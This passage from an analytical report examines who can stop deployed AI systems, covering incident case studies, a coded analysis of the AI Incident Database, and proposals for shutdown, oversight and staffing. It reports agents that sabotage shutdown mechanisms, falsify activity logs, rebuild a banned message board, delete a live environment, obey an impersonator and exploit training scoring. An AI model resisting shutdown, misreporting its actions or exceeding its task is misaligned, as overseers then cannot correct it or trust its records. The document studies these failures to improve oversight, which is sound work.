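Operators have a strong claim to control, because people with access to the machinery carried out all of these stops and repairs. Etsy's engineers found the fault, argued about it and fixed it, and there is no record that they asked anyone above them. Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with prosecution but couldn't turn off any servers. Operators also make many choices that no instruction covers, such as which explanation to test first.

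The withdrawal of Fable fits this view worst. Anthropic's staff knew the system better than any official did, and the company thought the order was wrong. They still turned the model off that evening, and although they were technically able to keep running it, they were not permitted to offer it to the public again for eighteen days.

Operators may also give up control without deciding to. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people who find AI agents useful review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally hand over decisions. The paper draws on 14 expert interviews and a literature review, so this conclusion is informed judgement, not measurement. In one of its examples, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live environment,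 causing a 13-hour outage. Whoever assigned the task presumably had the authority to forbid this, but had no reason to expect it.

### Owners and executives

Owners and executives are often absent during an incident, but their earlier decisions determine much of what happens. Waymo had decided how many remote agents to employ before the San Francisco power outage. Once requests came in faster than agents could answer them, no single agent could have prevented the queue. OpenAI's managers judged a new version of ChatGPT partly by whether people came back the next day, and Anthropic's default setting determined how much reasoning most Claude Code users got. Decisions about staffing, pace and limits also last for months, whereas an engineer's rollback may be undone by the next morning. Executives can also start the process of stopping a system. *The week that changed AI* traces the government's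 action against Fable to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

The July 2025 Grok incident is the hardest to reconcile with this view. Musk could choose a direction for the chatbot, but he said that several hours of work on the prompt did not produce the behaviour he wanted.

The claim that executives control systems through budgets and targets is also very hard to refute, because an investigator can trace almost any failure to something the company didn't pay for. A fair test would compare similar teams with different staffing or release schedules, as Xerox compared technicians with and without its database of repair tips. None of the ten incidents includes such a comparison, but they support the narrower claim that executives influence which interventions will be possible, often without knowing which ones their staff will need.

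### Divided control

Several delays built up where one party depended on another, as we would expect if nobody holds all of practical control. Four days passed between Hugging Face's public notice and OpenAI's discovery that its own tests were responsible. San Francisco's dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on the phone with Waymo, mostly on hold. Claude Code's users complained for weeks while engineers struggled to reproduce the faults. In each case, some people knew something was wrong and others had the means to stop it.

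Etsy is the clearest exception. For one afternoon its engineers had all four abilities, probably because the fault lay in software their own company had written and ran. OpenAI's 2024 outage also involved little division of these abilities. Its engineers knew the cause within minutes but then struggled with their own overloaded tools.

The definition of practical control also favours the answer that control is divided, because anyone who splits it into noticing, technical ability, permission and durability is likely to find that different people hold the parts. Calling control divided therefore explains little without saying who lacked what. The gaps differed across the cases, and a stop button would have helped with few of them. Michigan's nurses lacked access to the alert settings. At OpenAI, engineers lacked a working route to their clusters in 2024, the Model Behavior team lacked permission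 to block a launch in 2025, and security staff did not know what the test agents were doing in 2026.

With that detail added, divided control fits more of the incidents than either of the other two answers, though both still describe parts of the incidents well. Operators have the most control in the first hour of a fault that they can see and repair themselves, while executives have more influence in the months before it.

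### Claude in the Maven system

A developer also may not know how its model is being used when a customer runs it. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helps the US military select targets and reportedly used Claude in early 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played. Amodei also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

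If Amodei did not know what Claude did, he could vouch for the policy but not for how anyone applied it in that strike. Stan reports that the military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the platform, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers can work at once and may have chosen targets in advance, so this average doesn't show that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. But a person who approves a strike has practical control only if they have enough time and information to recognise a bad target.

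It is fairly well established that Anthropic could not stop Claude on the military's classified networks. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a court filing by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads the company's public-sector business, saying that Anthropic "does not have the access required to disable the technology". Those networks are not connected to the internet, a contractor manages them, and the Pentagon has to approve and install any update. Anthropic made the same argument before an appeals court, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios reports that the company also told the court it had no visibility into the deployed model and that the Pentagon could test models before using them.

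Anthropic had a reason to play down its power, because it was challenging the Pentagon's formal designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. But the government's case later relied less on Anthropic's control of the running model. At a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer stressed that Anthropic could slip a new restriction into each update. Anthropic's lawyer said the government had changed its argument only after learning that the company had no control after deployment.

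Anthropic could withdraw Fable in one evening, but its control over Claude on a classified network mostly ended at delivery. It could not see what Claude did there, though its training still influenced what Claude would refuse to do. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The court also reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

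A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask, and the Pentagon treated one such question from Anthropic as evidence of a threat. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record, which Bot Mutiny summarises, linked the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president in January. A Pentagon official wrote that it raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working, while Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

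The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations. The Pentagon feared that a supplier's restrictions would stop a system at the wrong moment, whereas safety advocates usually worry that nobody will be able to stop one. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor's open enforcement of its own limits. A judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation in August.

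The Pentagon's own control had limits too. It began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses, and expected removal to take at least three months, partly because operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into models. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. In July its lawyer told the San Francisco court that the removal would be finished by 30 September, almost seven months after the order.

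The military could perhaps have switched Claude off much faster in an emergency, and the lawsuits may have slowed the removal. But a commander with no replacement ready may hesitate to shut a system off, even when it can be done quickly.

The public record doesn't establish what Claude contributed to the Minab strike, whether the people approving it could have recognised the mistake, or who at Palantir or in the military could suspend the model during an operation. Anthropic clearly no longer controlled the running model, but it is unclear whether any other single party had full control.

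### What stopped 241 systems

A few detailed cases cannot show what usually happens when an AI system causes harm, so Perez looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit maintains. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers.

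The models first classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 of them. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez decided some of the disputed cases personally and resolved the rest with rules set in advance.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. The other 241 divide as follows.

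| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform, cloud company or other infrastructure provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

These figures support the cases on who stops a system. Institutions accounted for 87 per cent of the stops in the database, and no automatic cut-off ended any of the ten incidents.

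The 80 per cent figure is easy to misread because Perez counts a system as stopped only if it was interrupted while the harm was going on. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. A later patch does not count either, so some of the rollbacks and prompt changes that engineers rely on might not qualify.

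Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 ended within hours, and xAI needed no new law to restore its own prompt. Perez nevertheless classifies the episode as one that nobody stopped, for lack of legal authority. The 80 per cent is therefore not the share of faulty systems that nobody repaired.

### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of the retained incidents, but they would have agreed often by chance because "no stop" was so common. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

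*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63 per cent of incidents. The models thus achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. On whether a stop would have been feasible, they agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32.

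Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding in five. The error rate across the whole database may therefore be lower. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6 per cent had no stop, so disagreement between the models does not explain the main result.

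Reporting bias is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 AI systems go wrong and operators stop 900 of them in time. If reporters hear of 1 per cent of those 900 and 40 per cent of the other 100, the database will contain 9 systems that were stopped in time and 40 that were not. The share not stopped in time will be 82 per cent in the database, although the true share is 10 per cent. The real proportions are unknown. Perez acknowledges that quiet successes are less likely to enter the database. One such success was when the Google engineer unplugged a computer to prevent an outage.

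The detailed cases have roughly the opposite bias. Companies write postmortems about faults they have repaired, and the SNAFUcatchers chose incidents in which engineers had prevented something worse. Harmful systems may not generally get a response like those at Etsy or Michigan. The database includes many harms, such as the spread of deepfakes, for which no engineer was on call.

### Was the missing element legal or technical?

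In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but lacked something it required, which Perez classifies as legal or institutional authority in 506 incidents and technology in 126. Every incident in the database could have been stopped, at least in principle.

One coding rule enlarges the legal group by automatically classifying the gap as legal when people spread AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, through online platforms. The rationale is that these cases mainly need a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But according to the coding instructions, platforms also cannot reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical obstacle.

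Perez tests part of this effect. A related rule for settling disagreements decided 78 of the 506 gaps classed as legal, and counting all 78 as technical would lower the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent. The content rule also appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506. If all 249 counted as technical, only 257 of the 632 gaps would be legal, or 41 per cent. That assumption is extreme, since many deepfake victims do lack a quick legal remedy, but it shows that the finding that most gaps are legal depends heavily on one debatable choice about how to classify content harms.

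The content rule matters less for systems that act in the world. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, a definition that includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. In 30 of the 35 incidents where a stop was possible but absent for an agentic system, the missing element was technical. For non-agentic systems, it was legal in 87 per cent of such incidents. The missing element was also technical in 51 of the 64 incidents involving physical harm. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

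This reversal seems to conflict with the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI could have ended its test runs at any time. But Perez's technical category combines the ability to notice a problem with the means to act on it, which are separate in the detailed cases. For example, the category includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. OpenAI had the means to stop its runs but had not applied its monitoring software to them. Under Perez's scheme, that would probably count as an available stop that nobody used.

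Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez does not know why. One possible reason is that licensing agencies can suspend driverless cars, and another is that a crash is easier to trace to a particular machine than a false story is. The classification by autonomy is among the least reliable in the study, and Perez had not planned in advance to break down the legal and technical gaps by autonomy or type of harm.

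Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and one another kind of system. The data also end in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. They are reasonable evidence about machines on roads and in shopping malls, but very weak evidence about the agents now working inside AI companies.

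## What follows for shutdown, oversight and intervention

Perez counted 340 incidents in which somebody could have stopped the system but did not. A law requiring every system to have a stop button would have changed little in those cases. Pressing the button is only one step in stopping an AI system safely, and it is often the easiest.

### The steps of a workable stop

Suppose a retailer's AI agent pays 600 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each. After an update, it starts paying one refund in twenty twice.

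When an AI agent pays refunds it shouldn't, somebody has to notice, even though the payments go through normally and the customers who gain are unlikely to complain. An engineer then has to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the agent's instructions or the connection to the payment system. If the agent's control screen has frozen, she needs another way to stop it, such as cancelling its password at the bank. Once the payments stop, staff have to approve refunds by hand, because customers are still owed money. The engineer copies the logs before a restart erases them. Finally, someone decides when the agent may resume and what proof of repair is enough.

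OpenAI wiped its agents' improvised message board, but they built a new one within days of the restart. The company's hacking tests in July 2026 then went wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a UN panel's findings that the agents falsified their own activity logs.

| Step | What it requires | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | People or measurements that reveal it | OpenAI had not applied its monitoring software to the hacking tests |
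| Find the component | Knowledge of what changed | Anthropic took more than a week to find the Claude Code bug |
| Reach it | A route that does not depend on the failing system | OpenAI's engineers lost access to their clusters in 2024 |
| Stop it | A working control and permission to use it | Waymo suspended rides, but stalled cars stayed at junctions |
| Switch to a fallback | People or software with enough capacity | The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude |
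| Preserve evidence | Records that the system cannot alter | OpenAI's agents falsified their logs |
| Decide on a restart | A person with authority, and a test of the repair | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board |

A rule that requires only a stop button doesn't cover the other steps in a shutdown. The EU's AI Act also covers detection and requires deployers to keep the logs they control, but it mentions backup plans only as an option for providers and sets no rules for restarting the system.

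Perez's examples from older industries show how much depends on the other steps. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded, but staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar fault, and a gas release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers responsible for emergency shutdown. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

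A halted machine can also be dangerous. In 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut the engine off, as railway instructions directed. That cut the supply to the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The US regulators' handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better model for a restart. They grounded it in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause of two crashes. In November 2020 they let each aircraft fly again only after specified corrections.

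AI agents can be harder to stop because they may resist. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt. The rate was about 16 per cent in a test with more realistic scenarios, so the higher figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the experiments show that a written instruction is not a reliable control. However, a model can act only through the program that runs it, which is ordinary software. The retailer's engineer can cancel the agent's password at the bank whatever the model writes, as long as the agent cannot issue itself a new one.

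### What overseers need from operators

The overseer a company appoints under the AI Act will seldom carry out these steps herself. If she oversees a system that ranks job applicants, she needs logs showing which version and settings produced each ranking to tell whether a change in the results followed an update. She also needs alerts about whole groups of decisions.

She can use staffing figures to see how many people can change the system at a given hour, and whether they could cope with a sudden rise in requests like the one that produced the robotaxi backlog. She could also learn from the incident reports of the provider's other customers about faults that do not yet appear in her own firm's data.

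*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should ignore an AI agent's explanations of its own conduct and rely solely on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time. The falsified logs at OpenAI support ignoring the agent's explanations. But infrastructure records are not enough on their own, because they show what an agent did but not whether it was the right thing to do. To assess that, an overseer also needs complaints from users and the judgement of people who know the work.

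Perez proposes three changes to the AI Act that would help. Providers must already give authorities their testing records on request, and Perez would let deployers see them too. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must currently tell the provider first, and Perez would have it tell the authority at the same time. Under the third change, an authority that receives credible evidence from a deployer would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Providers can fairly object that testing records may contain trade secrets or help attackers, so Perez would limit access according to the recipient's role.

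### The moral crumple zone

A company that names an overseer without giving her enough power over the system may mainly have found someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little power over fails, which protects the system's reputation rather than a human.

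One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

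AI can put other workers in the same position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot and is blamed when she misses that it recommended the wrong medicine. Waymo's remote agents face a similar risk, since they lose their certification if they make a mistake, while nobody outside the company can easily examine its staffing decisions.

Elish's idea does not excuse everyone close to a failure. If xAI's account is accurate, the employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 had full control over that edit. A fair test of responsibility is whether a person had the information, time and tools to prevent the harm.

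People may not apply that test to themselves. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system limited overseers to one, two, four or six possible interventions. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be. An overseer with almost no choice may therefore hold the developer no more responsible than an overseer with several options would.

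A company can check for this problem before it appoints an overseer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to list four requirements for an effective overseer: knowledge of the system, power to affect it, control over one's own actions, and suitable motives. The company could test the first two by giving the proposed overseer a faulty set of rankings and asking her to find the fault and halt the system. If she can't, the company should change her tools or her job before appointing her.

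### Letting more people stop a system

Refineries and car factories let workers stop work without waiting for a senior manager. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and nobody may punish them for doing so. An AI company could similarly let customer-support staff pause a chatbot that is giving harmful advice.

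Giving people permission to intervene often achieves little on its own. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites research showing that they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Publicity may help. After Steven McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about its escalator stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. That is encouraging, but one rescue is not enough to establish that the campaign caused the faster response.

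The main drawback is false alarms. The English train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

A simple model shows how the benefit and the cost change as more people get access. Suppose a company has one serious fault a year, which costs *H* unless somebody stops the system. Each person with access has a chance *q* of noticing and stopping it, independently of the others, and makes *r* mistaken stops a year at a cost of *F* each. Adding the *n*th person is worthwhile as long as

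*q*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)*H* > *rF*.

Suppose a system would cause $1 million of expected harm a year if nobody could stop it (*H*). Each person with the power to stop it has a 20 per cent chance of preventing that harm (*q*) and stops it by mistake once every ten years (*r*), at a cost of $100,000 each time (*F*). The first person prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year, and each person's mistakes cost an average of $10,000 a year. The fourteenth person prevents about $11,000 of further harm and the fifteenth less than $9,000, so the company should give this power to no more than fourteen people. If a mistaken stop costs only $10,000, the limit rises to 24 people. Real limits may be lower, because people who know that others can act may be less likely to act themselves.

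The model also leaves out deliberate misuse. Ditz and colleagues warn that attackers may bribe or threaten people who have the power to intervene, and that a disgruntled employee with that power may use it to do damage. AI agents can also be too ready to obey. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

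Railways reduce the harm from false alarms by making the alarm's effect depend on where the train is. On modern British trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. The arrangement failed at London's Holland Park station in 2013, when passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little response and climbed out onto the track.

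An AI company could let any support worker return a chatbot to its last approved version for fifteen minutes, but let only a few people shut the service down completely. A malicious insider could then cause a series of short interruptions but not a long outage. Each temporary rollback would also page an engineer, and a person should reply to the worker immediately so that she knows someone is dealing with the problem.

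### Rehearsed stops

Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact". Airline pilots and nuclear operators practise emergencies in simulators. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 is the best argument for doing the same in AI operations. If engineers had practised removing a faulty program while the control plane was overloaded, they would probably have discovered beforehand that the overload would block their access.

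Four one-hour shutdown drills on a live service would use up 46 per cent of the downtime that a 99.9 per cent availability target allows in a year. Stopping only 5 per cent of the traffic would disrupt the service much less, but it could miss problems that appear only at full scale, as OpenAI's small test cluster did. An announced drill on a Tuesday morning, with the best engineers present, is also weak evidence of how a shutdown would go on a Sunday night. Unannounced drills are more realistic but more likely to cause a real outage.

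None of the AI laws that Perez describes requires a company to rehearse shutting down an AI system. China's rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require an emergency response plan. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closer, requiring banks and other financial firms to run yearly tests of their plans for recovering computer systems. But it is not specific to AI, and it mainly concerns restoring services.

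In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring used in training, and had frozen some training environments in April. Both actions affected models in training, so they provide little evidence about how quickly the company could halt a model that customers were using.

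### Minimum staffing

US nuclear plants must have a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift, and California hospitals must meet a minimum ratio of nurses to patients. Studies have linked lighter nursing workloads to fewer deaths, although hospitals that employ more nurses may also be better in other ways. The evidence for AI services is much weaker and comes mostly from incidents such as the robotaxi backlog.

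Keeping one position filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, a company needs about five. A rule that two people must always be available would therefore require about ten people, which a large AI company could easily afford but a start-up with eight engineers could not.

The best objection to a minimum headcount is that it is weak evidence of whether staff can cope with a sudden surge in work. Companies may also treat the legal minimum as the right number. A rule about response times would be harder to satisfy without the capacity to respond, because a company would have to show that, at a stated level of demand, someone able to change the system responds within a set number of minutes. California's 30-second rule for robotaxi telephone lines is a limit of this kind, but it covers only how quickly the call is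 answered.

Korea's newer AI law comes closest to requiring an operating role in general terms, because providers of high-impact AI must "assign human management and oversight". The passages Perez quotes do not specify how many people this requires or what hours they must work.

### Two people for a prompt change

Banks commonly require a second signature on large payments, and many software companies require a colleague to review new code. Requiring a second person to approve changes to system prompts would take little time, since an edit may be only one line long.

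An enforced second approval would have helped in some of the chatbot incidents but not in most. It could have stopped the unauthorised Grok edits of February and May 2025. Because people can bypass a review, as someone did in May, the software has to block any change with only one approval. The rule would not have prevented ChatGPT's flattery or Claude Code's limit on the length of answers, because those companies had approved the changes. The faulty Claude Code program had also passed several reviews. If an employee makes a change thinking that the owner would welcome it, a colleague may approve it for the same reason.

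The most serious drawback of requiring two people to approve a change is the delay in an emergency, when an engineer may have to wake a colleague before she can remove a harmful instruction. A company can avoid much of this delay by requiring two people to add an instruction but only one to restore the last approved version. The engineer could then act at once and have a colleague review the rollback in the morning. Urgent hotfixes that add new instructions would still need a second person, so the company would have to keep one on call or adopt a rule that an unreviewed hotfix expires after a few hours.

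### Regulators' access to operating staff

Written policies seldom show who can change a system at night. A regulator could learn much more by asking on-call engineers when they last rolled back a change, how long it took and whether anyone reversed the rollback.

Bank supervisors already work inside large banks, but their record is mixed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Results can be worse when the people with access are not independent. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check some of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

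In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access and the right to publish, and OpenAI made a matching promise. Perez points out that this arrangement rests on contracts, not law. Evaluators could also easily spend all their time on the models and never talk to the people who run them.

Interviews would take engineers away from other work and expose sensitive security details. The stronger objection is that staff may say little if their managers choose who speaks or can find out what they said. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk. An on-call engineer whose job is to keep servers running may not count as responsible for safety, although she may be the first to see that a model cannot be shut down.

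### Perez's two-layer reform

Perez's own proposal starts from the fact that nobody controls every part of an AI agent. Its first layer aims to ensure that somebody can stop a dangerous system. Each company that controls a point where the agent could be stopped, from the model to the power supply, would have to maintain a way to stop its part and use it when ordered. These companies would agree on a binding joint plan before the agent was deployed.

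The plan has to be binding because volunteers can leave. When a computer worm called Conficker spread in 2008, internet companies formed a group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members who disagreed would quit.

If serious harm were imminent, a government agency could also order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a particular activity. The order would have to give reasons, set the conditions for a restart, and expire soon unless the agency justified it again. Affected companies could get a prompt review. Anthropic had none of these guarantees during the eighteen days of restrictions on Fable.

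The second layer is for cases in which a stop fails. Machines under an agent's control would have a manual switch that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Some actions would take effect only after a delay, and essential records would be out of the agent's reach.

A delay can limit the retailer's losses from the faulty agent, which pays out 30 extra refunds an hour, or $1,200. If nobody notices for three hours, the retailer loses $3,600. If the bank holds each payment for two hours, the retailer can cancel the most recent $2,400 and loses only $1,200. But every customer who is owed a refund then waits two hours longer, every day, which is why Perez would reserve delays for actions that could do enough harm to justify them.

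The emergency power carries the greatest risk, because a badly aimed order to a cloud company could interrupt service for thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted all deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as too broad, and the government issued a second one with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez's requirement that an order identify the activity to be stopped would reduce this risk, but only if the agency understood the system well enough to identify that activity. Like export controls, the power would do little about models that people had already downloaded.

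### A named executive and an outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to say no. Under their proposal, a named senior person would own every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, any challenge and the reply. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

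A supervisory team would work inside the company but be independent of it, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. Its head could block a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a certain level of capability or letting agents run outside a test environment. A company could begin alone by publishing who holds each power, and contracts and laws would follow.

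This approach fits the launch of ChatGPT's flattering update well. The Model Behavior team's doubts would have been on record, and the executive who overrode them would have had to write down why. The approach is less suited to the break-in at Hugging Face, because an executive's name on the decision to run the tests would not have told OpenAI's security staff what the agents were doing. The proposal itself assumes that other people will supply the monitoring and the means of shutdown. Perez's reform addresses that gap more directly for a system that is already running.

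Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. They would therefore judge a decision by whether it was reasonable when the executive made it, not by how it turned out. They acknowledge that no theory they cite shows their measures will work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its success.

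*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes holding the people who configure an AI agent strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they were not careless. A company could then not blame the agent's own reasoning. Liability would give the company a good reason to invest in monitoring and staff, but if it fell on the engineer who typed in the settings, that engineer would become another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent.

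On 29 September 2026, the US president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that adopts part of the executive-centred approach. It recommends internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. According to Perez, it does not mention halting an AI system.
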